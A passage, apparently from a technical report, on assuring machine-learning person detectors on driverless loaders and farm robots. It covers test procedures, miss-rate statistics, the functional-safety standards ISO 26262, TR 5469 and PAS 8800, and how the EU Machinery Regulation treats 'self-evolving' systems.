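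Driving slowly is another substitute for detection. Tiusanen and colleagues report that the standard for driverless industrial trucks allowed only 0.3 m/s in a restricted zone if the truck could not detect people ahead, and 1.2 m/s if it could. A robot hoeing a strip 3 m wide has to travel 3.3 km to cover a hectare, which takes 20 minutes at 10 km/h but just over three hours at 0.3 m/s. Three hours may be acceptable for a small robot that needs no driver on board. However, the truck standard also restricted that zone to authorised people, so it required separation as well as low speed.

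### Tests with dummies and people

Published miss rates for detecting people in working fields are hard to find. Recent work on farm machines has mostly produced test procedures, which differ in the kinds of people they represent.

Piovaccari and colleagues describe the ISO test obstacle as representing a seated person. The Japanese tractor test uses it to represent both people and objects. Testers place obstacles in front of and behind the tractor, which must warn people nearby and stop without touching anything. An optional test checks whether the tractor and its implement detect someone in the hazard zone before setting off, a situation KAN raises as a concern in its third principle.

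The French protocols, from a project called ARPA, test the detection of people and objects separately. One protocol places the ISO obstacle in a chamber with artificial fog and rain. A trial run without any obstacle comes first and can show whether the weather alone triggers a detection. Another protocol uses a heated dummy of a child in a field or between orchard rows. The dummy stands, lies along the machine's path or lies across it, and the machine has to stop before it or its implement touches the dummy.

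The child dummy makes the French test demanding, but KAN's fourth principle requires at least six combinations of age and posture, and the test covers only two. Heating the dummy lets a thermal camera detect it, but detection is easier on a cool morning than on a summer afternoon when the soil is as warm as skin.

The number of trials matters as much as their design. If testers repeated each of the three dummy positions ten times and the machine stopped every time, the 30 successes would show, with 95% confidence, only that its miss rate is below about 10%. That result would justify further testing, but not driverless work beside a footpath.

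In Britain, the Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet) has written procedures for live tests. Under its *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), testers record each detection, its distance, the lighting and anything blocking the view, and report detection rates for each scenario as well as overall. Separate rates are necessary because a good average can hide poor results in one scenario, as it did with SMIRK's construction worker. ARRNet's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025) adds the reaction time and the final distance from the obstacle, which matter because a machine can detect everyone and still stop too late.

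Both procedures also record false detections, because a machine can avoid every miss by stopping almost all the time. A laboratory study of camera-based tracking reported no misses for its one participant, but false alarms in 65% of frames. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) attributes this to the stopping rule, which used the person's sideways position but not their distance ahead. A tractor with this rule would hardly ever miss anyone in its way if it measured sideways position accurately, but it would also stop for a walker on a footpath 200 m ahead.

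The 2026 paper recommends running the same stopping rule on the person's true position as well as on the detector's estimate. If the false stops remain with the true position, the rule causes them, and a better camera will not help. The paper also recommends counting the misses that occur because the detector reported no person, since no stopping rule can correct those.

The closest figure for detection comes from Zimmermann and colleagues, who tested a detector on bad-weather photographs and found that it detected 66% of the people in them. A tractor would take more than one picture of each person, but the figure gives little reason to assume that misses are rare.

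### How many hours without a miss

Suppose a manufacturer runs its machines for T hours and they never miss a person. If misses occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

The manufacturer therefore needs about 3 million hours without a miss to show that the rate is below one in a million hours. One machine would have to run continuously for about 340 years. Farm machines work seasonally, so 300 machines each running 1,000 hours a year would take ten years. A single miss during that time would raise the hours needed to about 4.7 million.

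Tiusanen and colleagues give performance level d (PL d) as the target for detecting people near heavy mobile machines. PL d limits dangerous hardware failures to one per million hours. The limit does not cover cases where the hardware works but fails to recognise a person. Applying the same limit to missed people is an analogy that ISO 13849-1 does not prescribe.

The analogy gives a sense of scale, but it is arguably too lenient. A failed relay endangers nobody if a mechanic replaces it before anyone walks in front of the tractor, whereas a detector can only miss a person who is already there. Even for hardware, the target is less definite outdoors than it looks. Tiusanen and colleagues note that no standard defined the outdoor conditions in which a sensor has to reach PL d. A requirement to work "in fog" is of little use unless it specifies the fog's density and droplet size.

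Engineers can calculate the failure rate of a machine's brakes from the known failure rates of the parts, so nobody has to run the machine for 340 years to prove that its brakes reach PL d. They can't calculate the rate of missed people this way, so the manufacturer has to rely much more on testing the whole system.

### Converting misses per encounter into misses per hour

Waiting for people to wander into a field is an inefficient test. It is quicker to stage encounters, in which a dummy or a protected volunteer is in the machine's path and the machine has to stop. The results convert into an hourly rate as follows:

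λ = n × p

Here n is the number of encounters per hour in normal use, and p is the probability that the machine misses the person for the whole encounter. If a person gets in the way once every 100 hours and the machine misses one person in 1,000, the rate is 0.01 × 0.001, or one miss in 100,000 hours, which is ten times the PL d ceiling.

The table shows how well the detector would have to perform in three hypothetical fields to stay within the ceiling. By the same reasoning as for hours, demonstrating a miss rate of p takes about 3/p encounters without a miss.

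| Field | Encounters per hour | Highest acceptable miss rate | Staged encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced, with locked gates | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Open but remote | 1 in 100 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Crossed by a busy footpath | 1 per hour | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

At 20 staged encounters an hour, the fenced field takes 15 hours of testing, the remote field 1,500 and the footpath 150,000. Keeping people out therefore removes the need for most of the evidence that the machine can detect them. A fence that cuts encounters by a factor of 100 has the same effect on the calculation as a detector that misses 100 times fewer people, and the fence is much easier to build.

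The manufacturer still needs evidence that the fence works. Showing that people get in less than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours of observation without an intrusion, which is a hundredth of the 3 million hours in the direct test.

The multiplication also assumes that the fence does not change who is encountered. Suppose 100 people a year get in a tractor's way on an open field. Ninety-five are adults walking upright, whom the machine misses once in 1,000 encounters, and five are children playing in the crop, whom it misses once in 20. The machine can then be expected to miss 0.095 adults and 0.25 children a year, or 0.345 people in total. Now suppose signs and a low fence keep out all the adults but none of the children. Encounters fall by 95%, but expected misses fall by only 28%. This is one reason for KAN to mention children explicitly.

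Test results per image need another conversion before they can serve as p. In a road example, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) assumes that a car's software stops tracking a stationary car ahead after the detector misses it in nine consecutive images, and that five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed the car in each image independently with a probability of 10%, the chance of missing it in a given run of 14 images would be 10⁻¹⁴. But misses in a field are not always independent, because a person behind a row of maize stays hidden from one image to the next. If in 1% of encounters the crop hides someone until it is too late to stop, p is at least 1%, however well the detector performs on the other images.

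Staged encounters have the same weakness as the staged crossings in the quarry, because the testers choose the situations. Thirty thousand trials with one dummy on a mown meadow would show very little about whether the machine can detect a child kneeling in tall maize in August.

### Retraining and new crops

All these calculations assume that the miss rate stays constant, but retraining may change it. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 machines that each work 1,000 hours a season, and retrains the detector every winter. One season gives a million hours of operation and, if there are no misses, an upper bound of three misses per million hours. If the count restarts with each new version, the bound never falls to one miss per million hours, even after 20 seasons without a miss.

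Starting from zero is stricter than necessary, because the manufacturer can run the new version on recordings of earlier encounters. At one encounter per 100 hours, the season would have supplied about 10,000 of them. If the new version detects everybody in the recordings, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about three in 10,000 people in similar encounters. That is not enough to meet the limit of one in 10,000 for the remote field in the table. The manufacturer can therefore use the recordings to detect that retraining has made the detector much worse, but not to replace all the evidence it had for the old version.

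A new crop can weaken the evidence even if the software stays the same. Suppose the machines have completed 3 million hours without a miss, but only 5% of those hours were in tall maize. The 150,000 hours in maize give an upper bound of one miss in 50,000 hours there, which is 20 times the bound for all crops together. The maize bound is the relevant one for a farmer who grows only maize.

Some systems do cope with a change in a field's appearance. *LeCropFollow* (2026) tested a robot's navigation in the same maize plantation at flowering, when dense leaves often blocked its sensors, and after harvest, when stalks and bare soil remained. Neither the number of collisions nor the distance travelled without a collision differed significantly between the two stages. However, the comparison used only a dozen runs at flowering, too few to exclude a moderate difference, and the robot averaged about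 five collisions per run at that stage. The results also provide little evidence about detecting people, because the test was of navigation between crop rows.

A manufacturer could begin with crops in which people remain visible, such as sugar beet up to 40 cm high, and add taller ones as evidence accumulates. Leaving the farmer to check the height would be an organisational measure. The tractor could instead measure the crop itself and not start if it was too tall, in keeping with KAN's order of priorities.

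## Attempts to fit learned components into functional-safety standards

Even a tractor that works only in low crops needs a learned detector to find people, and its manufacturer has to show that it developed the detector carefully enough. Functional-safety standards list accepted techniques for developing software, but they were designed for code written by programmers. Much of the effort to adapt them to learned components has come from the car industry, where researchers checked in 2017 how many of the listed techniques still applied.

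### The 2017 audit of ISO 26262

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Rick Salay and two colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada examined the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. The standard gives each safety requirement a level from ASIL A, the least strict, to ASIL D. Its tables list how strongly it recommends each software technique at each level. For example, it makes no recommendation about running an independent second system in parallel at levels A and B, recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D.

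The team counted 75 techniques, of which 34 concern individual units of software and 41 concern the architecture that connects them. The team assumed that developers would program the architecture conventionally and use learning only inside units, so they sorted the 34 unit techniques by whether developers could still use them.

| Technique | Verdict for a learned component | Reason |
|---|---|---|
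| Testing boundary values | Applies unchanged | It uses only inputs and outputs |
| Injecting faults | Applies unchanged | Testers can break links in a network or change its stored numbers at random |
| Walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code together | Needs adapting | People cannot follow a network's stored numbers as they follow code |
| Not using one variable name for several purposes | Does not apply | A trained model has nothing that corresponds to variable names |

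About 40% of the unit techniques, or roughly 14, did not apply at all. The share was similar among the techniques that the standard recommends or highly recommends. Many of the others applied unchanged, but most of the highly recommended ones among them were for the lower ASILs, where less is at stake. The team traced the problem to the standard's bias towards programming languages such as C and Java, which also makes other well-established programming styles hard to use.

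*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* counted 83 methods a year later, so the total depends partly on what counts as a separate method. A count also gives every technique equal weight, however useful it is. A tester can check the boundary of the loader's scanner rule by placing posts at 3.9 m and 4.1 m. The same technique is counted as applicable to a network that receives photographs, but nobody can locate the boundary between a picture of a person and a picture of gravel.

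Code coverage, the share of a program that a set of tests has run, also loses its value. If a program contains the line "if the distance is below 4 m, stop", a test with an object at 10 m never reaches the stop command, and the coverage figure shows that the command was not tested. A typical neural network performs the same multiplications on every image, so one photograph of an empty yard can give 100% coverage even if no test has included a person.

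### Changing the rules for learned components

Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard specify the purpose of a technique rather than the technique itself. The rule against reusing variable names, for example, is meant to prevent confusion that could hide mistakes, so the standard could instead ask for any accepted technique that makes the implementation clearer. For a learned component, that might be a tool that shows which parts of an image influenced the output. Compliance would be harder to assess, however, because deciding whether a new tool makes a network clear enough takes more judgment than checking whether a programmer reused a name.

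They also doubted that better data alone could make a learned component reliable enough for a high ASIL, because the number of possible situations grows too fast as more properties matter. Suppose ten properties of a quarry scene matter, such as posture, clothing, distance and light, and each can take five values. These give about 9.8 million combinations (5¹⁰), and 40,000 photographs can cover at most 0.4% of them. The team therefore wanted the standard to require protection against the component's errors. One option was to compare separately trained detectors and treat a disagreement as a warning. Another was to restrict the learned component to a predefined set of safe actions.

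A partial specification can help too. If no pedestrian is taller than 9 feet (2.7 m), software can discard anything detected as a pedestrian that exceeds this height. This removes some false alarms, but it doesn't find people the detector misses.

The team advised against end-to-end learning, in which one model turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a system has no stable units for an assessor to examine, and retraining it on slightly different data can completely rearrange its internal structure. Some developers now go against this advice by building driving systems around one large model for images, language and actions.

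### Assessing Apollo for a Dutch motorway

The 2017 audit showed which techniques developers could use, but not whether any real driving software met requirements written for learning. *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) examined this for Apollo, open-source driving software led by the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers assessed the perception system of Apollo 7.0 for use on 3.4 km of the A270 motorway. They worked in five steps:

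1. Describe the operational design domain, here the stretch of motorway.
2. Identify hazards, assess their risks and derive safety goals for the whole vehicle.
3. Use fault trees to break these goals down into goals for individual components.
4. Write safety requirements, with separate lists for traditional software and for machine learning.
5. Compare each requirement with Apollo's design, and record a verdict and the reason for it.

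A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards through its possible causes. A car might hit a stationary truck, for example, because perception did not report the truck, because the planning software did not respond to it, or because the brakes failed. Perception might fail to report the truck because the camera network and the laser network both missed it, or because the program that combines their results discarded a correct detection. The combining program is traditional software, so engineers can write an ordinary requirement for it. The networks need requirements specific to learning, such as how the developers chose the training data.

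The researchers identified 58 safety requirements and found that Apollo's design met 38 of them (66%). It met every requirement for traditional software but failed most of those specific to machine learning.

The researchers counted a requirement as met if they found a suitable design choice, without showing that the choice works on the road. The method can also count a requirement as unmet when it was met, since the researchers relied on the code and other material available to them and could have missed an undocumented precaution. Apollo's developers also did not design it specifically for the A270. Even so, the study shows that engineers can derive requirements for learned components from hazards in the usual way. Because these requirements are written down, developers can see which ones the components fail and correct the failures.

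### Classifying AI by its role and by the available methods

In January 2024, ISO/IEC published TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a general document on functional safety and AI. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Because it is a technical report, it provides information rather than requirements that a product can conform to.

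The report classifies AI in two ways. One is by usage level, which describes the AI's role. The table illustrates the six usage levels with possible uses on the quarry loader.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the loader |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make its decisions automatically | A person detector that triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, unable to make its decisions automatically | A diagnostic program that tells a mechanic the scanner is wearing out |
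| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that calculates the settings of the stopping function |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool that helps to design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A route planner that often steers close to people |
| D | Outside the safety function and reliably kept from affecting it | A program that estimates how much gravel is in the bucket |

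The technology class describes how far engineers can apply existing functional-safety standards to the AI. They can develop and review Class I technology using those standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate set of methods is known for Class III.

The class does not depend on whether a product's brochure mentions AI. ISO/IEC explain that a model can be transparent and sufficiently complete if it rests on a known scientific relationship. For example, an engineer could fit the loader's braking distance to test data using the formula

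d = k × v²

Here v is the speed in metres per second, and the data determine only k. If the loader brakes at 2 m/s², physics gives k = 1 / (2 × 2) = 0.25. If the fit gave 0.15 instead, the engineer would know that something is wrong with the data or the fit. This model would probably be Class I even though its behaviour comes partly from data. The person detector has millions of numbers determined by data, and engineers have no formula to check them against.

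### An offline tool, a planner and a person detector

An offline design tool might use a learned model to suggest how far ahead the loader's scanner should reach. The stopping function's decisions are automated, so the tool belongs at level B1. The tool may be class II or III, but its result is a single distance that an engineer can check with the braking formula and a test in the yard. If the tool produced a large network that ran on the loader, checking that network would be about as hard as checking the tool.

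A learned planner that steers the loader while a conventional scanner stops it is harder to place, but it belongs at level C rather than level D unless the manufacturer can limit the planner's effect on how often people depend on the scanner. This effect matters even though the scanner works in the same way whatever the planner does. Suppose a dangerous failure in the scanner can stay hidden until a mechanic checks it, which happens after every 40 hours of operation. On average, the loader then works for 20 more hours without protection. If people need the scanner once in 1,000 hours with a careful planner, there is a 2% chance that they will need it during that time. If they need it once an hour with a careless planner, the chance is about 97%, and there would be about 20 dangerous encounters on average, 1,000 times as many as with the careful planner.

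*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) gives a recent example of level D. A learned system predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread through a room and shows the prediction to the operators. Because an independent emergency shutdown runs on conventional safety logic, the developers classify the learned system as level D and apply existing methods of risk reduction. This is reasonable for the shutdown, since a bad prediction cannot disable it. But an operator who trusts a wrong prediction might enter a dangerous part of the room, and that hazard needs a separate assessment.

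The person detector that triggers the stop belongs at level A1, where an error directly disables the protection. It is at best Class II, which would require the manufacturer to find methods that make up for what existing standards lack. For an open yard at PL d, the available monitors and tests don't do this, so Class III seems more accurate. A detector for one indoor aisle with fixed lighting and trained staff might qualify as Class II.

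Two assessors could disagree about that boundary because they would have to judge whether the available methods are good enough. The manufacturer hoped the classification would settle that question. ISO/IEC present the scheme as an example and its risk ratings as qualitative, so a manufacturer still needs evidence after assigning a class.

### Methods for Class II

For AI that cannot directly comply with existing standards, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, deriving a model from the data, and producing outputs in operation. At each stage, developers choose the properties that matter, such as robustness, then look for methods and acceptance criteria. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a set of slides on a late draft of TR 5469, shows that criteria can apply to single pixels, images, sequences of images or whole datasets. For example,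 SMIRK's limit on misses in five successive images is a criterion for sequences. The scheme helps developers find gaps in their criteria, but they still have to decide which thresholds are safe enough.

The slides also present three ways to contain a learned component's errors. A conventional back-up can take over when a check detects an unsafe condition, and may simply stop the machine. A supervisor can keep the component within fixed limits, such as a maximum speed near the pile. If neither is possible, developers can combine several learned components and compare their outputs.

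Combining detectors requires a rule for disagreements. Suppose three detectors each report a person in 1% of images of an empty yard. If any one of them can stop the loader, false alarms may occur in up to 3% of those images. If two must agree, there will be fewer false alarms, but the loader won't stop when only one detector finds a person. Letting any detector stop the loader is safer, but more working time is lost to false alarms.

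Egawa and Mariani recommend making the components as different as possible, with separate teams, training data, sensors and labelling rules. Separate labelling rules could help detect the worker in a rain cape if one team labels every human shape and the other labels everything that isn't gravel. Bloomfield and Rushby warned that even then, the detectors can't be assumed to fail independently. Heavy dust, for example, may cause all of them to fail.

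TR 5469 also warns against letting a model continue to learn in service. The model's behaviour then drifts from that of the version engineers tested, so the test results gradually become weaker evidence. A manufacturer can avoid this by freezing the model and treating every update as a change to the safety system.

### TS 22440 and PAS 8800 in late 2026

ISO and IEC are turning TR 5469 into a technical specification, TS 22440, which can contain requirements. They registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1: Requirements* as a new project in May 2024. Part 2 will provide guidance. Its proposed scope again covers AI inside safety functions, conventional protection around AI, and AI in development, and adds general advice on how security threats can affect safety. According to BSI, the scope is the same as that of TR 5469.

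*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain examples of application. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. None of the three parts appears to have been published by early October 2026.

In December 2024, ISO published a dedicated document for car makers, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (PAS 8800). It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. A draft from August 2024 has chapters on choosing architectures and on data, and gives advice on metrics, thresholds and deriving safety requirements. These topics match the gaps that Salay and colleagues found in ISO 26262, and the document would have been directly relevant to the Apollo assessment.

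PAS 8800 focuses on machine learning but doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. It gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, so it would help more with the loader's detector than with the offline design tool. In February 2026, ISO moved the document to stage 90.92, which means it is due for revision, so developers who adopt it now can expect changes.

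Neither PAS 8800 nor TS 22440 gives a manufacturer a presumption of conformity for machinery. PAS 8800 applies to series-production road vehicles, which excludes the loader. TS 22440 is broad enough to cover machinery, but it is not a harmonised standard. A manufacturer can still borrow methods from both, provided it justifies their use on its own machine.

The machinery committee has published its own technical report, TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021), on what machine learning means for users of ISO 12100. It separates examples in which learning has implications for safety from those in which it doesn't, which helps a manufacturer decide whether its own use of learning raises a safety problem. However, the report is only a few pages long and, like TR 5469, provides information rather than requirements.

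### Whether to allow learning in safety functions

The older standards discourage the use of learned components. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general functional-safety standard, does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above. The paper describes IEC 62061, a machinery standard derived from IEC 61508, as equally rigid. The loader's stop needs PL d, which corresponds to SIL 2, the lowest level at which AI is discouraged. However, the entry in IEC 61508-3 concerns AI used to correct faults, and it is debatable whether it also covers a person detector.

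The reasons for the recommendation do apply to a detector. AI can make it harder to show that software is correct, simple, predictable and testable, and people may feel safe only because they lack information about its weaknesses. A separate 2020 technical report on trustworthy AI took a similar position. According to *AI at work*, the report referred only to classic protection, such as light barriers, for safety-critical functions.

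Staying below SIL 2 would not solve the loader's problem. SIL 1 allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and the detector missed people in 2 × 10⁻³ crossings per hour, 200 times that limit. As with PL d, the comparison is only an analogy, but it shows that the objection to the detector doesn't rest only on an old table.

Excluding learned components works well on the haul road, where the scanner can provide the necessary protection. An assurance case for a learned detector would take much longer than assessing the scanner and provide weaker evidence, so it would be hard to justify using the detector as the only protection there.

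However, a component excluded from the safety function can still cause harm. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) criticises the treatment of car components rated "QM", for which ISO 26262 requires ordinary quality management but no safety management. Developers often leave AI components with this rating out of rigorous safety evaluation, although a small perception error can still lead to an accident. The careless planner at level C is an example.

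People can also come to depend on a component that officially has no safety role. Suppose the loader's network slows the machine whenever it detects someone, and the scanner makes the final stop. Truck drivers who see the loader slow down every day may start walking closer to it. If the network then misses one of them, the loader approaches at full speed and only the scanner can stop it. Salay and colleagues wanted ISO 26262 to broaden its definition of a hazard to include harm from such interactions between people and automation, even when nothing malfunctions.

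The case for allowing a learned detector is strongest at the gravel pile, where the scanner would prevent the loader from filling its bucket. Without a learned detector, the manufacturer has to keep people away or keep a driver in the cab. A driver can miss someone behind the machine, so having one is not necessarily safer. A fair comparison would need the miss rates of drivers and detectors in the same yard, and a detector that did better on average might still be more likely to miss someone crouching or wearing a rain cape.

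An assurance case could present such a comparison, but it could not make up for missing evidence. An assessor who accepted the SMIRK team's conclusion without recalculating the results would have overlooked how often the system failed to detect the construction worker. Allowing learned components therefore requires assessors who have access to the test data and know enough to analyse it, whereas checking a conventional stop mostly requires familiar documents and calculations.

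Restricting access to the pile, like fencing a field, would reduce the number of staged encounters needed to support the manufacturer's claim. The testers would still have to choose realistic encounters, including some with people who had got past a gate in ways the designers hadn't expected.

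## The EU Machinery Regulation and its 2026 amendment

Restricting access to the gravel pile reduces the evidence the loader's manufacturer needs, but the law determines who has to examine it. On 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive. Its strictest rules on machine learning apply to systems with "self-evolving behaviour", which lawmakers did not define. The loader's person detector learns from photographs before sale and does not change afterwards. If the phrase covers such a detector, a notified body has to examine it; otherwise, the manufacturer may be able to assess it instead.

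The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on machinery products* (2021) explains why the Directive needed replacing. The Directive assumes that a driver or operator is responsible for a machine's movement, and has no requirements for machines without one. The Commission was also concerned that software updates could change a machine's behaviour after sale, and that manufacturers might not be able to assess all the risks of machine learning beforehand.

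The law that applies to each machine depends on when the manufacturer first supplies it. A loader sold under the Directive in December 2026 can stay on the market, but an identical one first supplied in February 2027 must meet the new requirements.

### Software and outside assessment

Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component can be physical or digital, and the list of examples includes software that ensures safety functions. Person-detection software sold to loader manufacturers would therefore need its own conformity assessment and CE mark. This applies only to components sold independently, so a detector that a manufacturer trains and installs in its own loaders is legally part of the loader.

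The Regulation defines a safety function much as engineers do, but adds that it must carry out a protective measure against a risk. A detector that stops the loader when it detects a person clearly has such a function.

Annex I has two parts, which list the products that need special assessment. For products in Part A, the manufacturer must always involve a notified body, which can examine a sample of the design, the company's whole quality system, or each machine individually. For products in Part B, the manufacturer can do the assessment alone only if it follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt if the standards organisations fail to deliver suitable standards. Manufacturers assess unlisted machines without a notified body.

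Part A has two entries on machine learning. One covers safety components that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The other covers machines with such systems built in, but only those systems need outside assessment. For the loader, a notified body would examine the detector but not the bucket or the engine.

Outside assessment has a practical advantage because a notified body could inspect test results that the manufacturer keeps confidential. It might notice that a detector often misses people in work clothes, as SMIRK's did. But like the manufacturer, it would have no accepted miss rate to judge the detector against, so its involvement cannot replace missing evidence.

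### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

"Self-evolving" can be read narrowly, to cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or broadly, to also cover models that developers train and then freeze. Intertek (2025) supports the broad reading. It argues that a trained model's unpredictability comes from the learning process, whether or not the learning continues, and that the evolution happens during training but its effects appear in operation. It concludes that most learned components will probably fall under the stricter rules. This argument deserves consideration on its merits, although Intertek sells certification services and would benefit if more products needed assessment.

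Several passages of the law fit the narrow reading better. Manufacturers must consider hazards that could arise over a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour, which implies that the evolution continues after sale. The entries in Part A also use "self-evolving" and "machine learning" together, and the first term would be redundant if every trained model were self-evolving.

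The law's history supports the same conclusion. In 2021, the European Commission said the list of high-risk machines should include, for example, machinery with AI systems that fulfil a safety function. That description would clearly cover a frozen detector, but the wording that became law is narrower.

The purpose of the rules supports the broad reading. The Commission treated the difficulty of assessing machine learning before sale as a separate problem from updates that change a machine afterwards. The first problem applies fully to a frozen detector. The detector also meets two of the criteria for adding dangerous products to Part A, a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks.

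The narrow reading would also leave few products for these entries to cover. The Machinery Regulation separately prohibits a machine from changing its own settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if this could lead to a hazardous situation. A manufacturer whose detector learns in the quarry would have to show that this learning can't make it dangerous. ISO/IEC TR 5469 already warns against such learning, so cautious manufacturers are likely to avoid it.

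The law's wording therefore better supports the narrow reading, while its purpose better supports the broad one. EU courts consider both wording and purpose, so a manufacturer that relies on the narrow reading takes a legal risk. CEMA, the European association of farm-machinery manufacturers, tells members in its summary *The new Machinery Regulation is published* that self-evolving systems need a notified body. However, it repeats the law's phrase without saying whether that phrase includes frozen models.

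### The Commission's unfinished guidance

The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation that could address the question. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest* (2025) invited organisations and experts to help write the guide. One subgroup is working on AI safety functions and software as a safety component, and another on autonomous mobile machines, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a progress report from a company that sells CE-marking software.

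The first four chapters appeared as drafts on 19 October 2026, and the Commission's expert group on machinery endorsed them on 5 November. They cover seat restraints, vibration, overhead power lines, and the protection of control systems against corruption, including cyberattacks. IBF Solutions reported on 11 November that the editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions and was still finalising the notes on autonomous machines. Manufacturers therefore had no published chapter on either subject about ten weeks before the law was due to apply.

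Even a finished chapter of the guide would not bind a court on the meaning of "self-evolving". The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April meeting, records that the Commission confirmed the guide is purely supportive. When ETUI, the research institute of Europe's trade unions, asked at the same meeting whether the guide could clear up an ambiguous requirement on seat belts, Member States replied that courts would ultimately follow the legal text.

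The Commission can also change Annex I, so it could add frozen detectors explicitly or move a category from one part to the other. It has commissioned a study of accident data on high-risk machinery. At the April meeting, stakeholders said that any additions to the list should come with a review of which categories to remove, and that the study should establish whether the machine was at fault in each accident. This is difficult when the machine has a learned component, because an investigator who finds every part working could wrongly conclude that the machine was not at fault.

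### The two readings applied to the loader's detector

The table shows how the two readings affect a person detector that its developers froze before sale.

| Question | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses a detector sold separately? | The manufacturer alone if suitable standards cover everything; otherwise a notified body | Always a notified body |
| Who assesses a detector that the loader's manufacturer builds in? | The manufacturer | A notified body, for the detector only |
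| Must the control system record its safety decisions? | No specific duty | Yes, and keep the data for a year |

The two readings differ less in the first row than they seem to. Part B lists protective devices designed to detect people and makes no exception for frozen models. A company that sells a camera and a trained network together as a person detector could avoid involving a notified body only if a standard covered the network's ability to recognise people. No machinery standard does this yet, so the company would have to involve a notified body on either reading.

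The second row matters more. An independently sold safety component can be a listed product, but an in-house detector is only a part of the loader, and Annex I does not list wheel loaders. On the narrow reading, a manufacturer could therefore avoid outside assessment by developing the same detector itself instead of buying it, even though the danger to workers would be the same. This seems odd, which is another argument for the broad reading, although lawmakers sometimes create such gaps.

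Decision records would help after an accident. Suppose the loader hits someone and the network had output "gravel" for the previous two seconds. An authority inspecting the loader might find only that the brakes and camera work, but a record of the network's outputs would let it distinguish this from a brake failure. The duty to keep such records for one year covers self-evolving machines designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. Manufacturers need to provide the data only when an authority makes a reasoned request to check conformity.

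According to the European Commission, certificates issued under the Directive stay valid until they expire, but a product that falls under new AI requirements needs a supplementary one. The notified body can limit this second examination to the AI.

### Duties for autonomous machines and their supervisors

The Machinery Regulation also sets requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, which apply however courts interpret "self-evolving". It defines this as mobile machinery with a mode in which the machine ensures all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. A driverless loader that used only conventional programming would therefore have to meet these requirements too.

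The manufacturer must choose at least one of two protective measures, or both if the risk assessment shows that both are necessary:

- The machine works in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around its edge.
- The machine has devices intended to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby if they could create a risk.

A quarry could therefore use light beams around the pile instead of a learned detector. A farm robot in an open field would normally need detection, because nobody can enclose every field it works in. Like KAN's phrase "sufficiently reliably", the Regulation doesn't specify an acceptable miss rate. But it requires that towed equipment create no risk to people in the danger zone, which supports KAN's demand that the safety system take account of a wide hoe behind a tractor.

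The Regulation excludes tractors covered by separate EU tractor law, but not machinery mounted on them. A self-propelled weeding robot would typically count as machinery, while the legal position of a driverless tractor depends on tractor law.

Where relevant, an autonomous machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from it remotely. Through this function, the supervisor can only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The information must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's movements and alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that require intervention.

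The control system must also perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor gives the orders. This is a sensible response to the weakness found in the harvester study, because a manufacturer can't satisfy the law by relying on a distant person to stop a machine within half a second. Under the Regulation, designers must also avoid monitoring that requires long concentration, which limits their reliance on someone watching a screen all day.

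The duty to alert the supervisor is much harder to fulfil when perception fails. If the network mistakes a crouching worker for gravel, its output will not trigger an alert. The supervisor might see the worker on a camera image, but only if they are watching that machine at the time.

One sentence in these rules seems badly drafted. It lets the supervisor act only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area and the protective devices are operational. This makes sense for starting or moving the machine, but read literally, the sentence would also block a remote stop when the camera link or the person detector failed, which is when a stop is most needed. A separate rule requires the emergency stop to work at all times, so it would be sensible for designers to keep the remote stop available too. The unfinished guidance on autonomous machines would be a good place to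 clarify this.

### When an update makes someone a manufacturer

A professional who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, including a new conformity assessment for the machine or the affected part. Under the Machinery Regulation, a modification can be physical or digital. To count as substantial, it must meet all of these conditions:

1. It happens after the machine goes on the market or into service.
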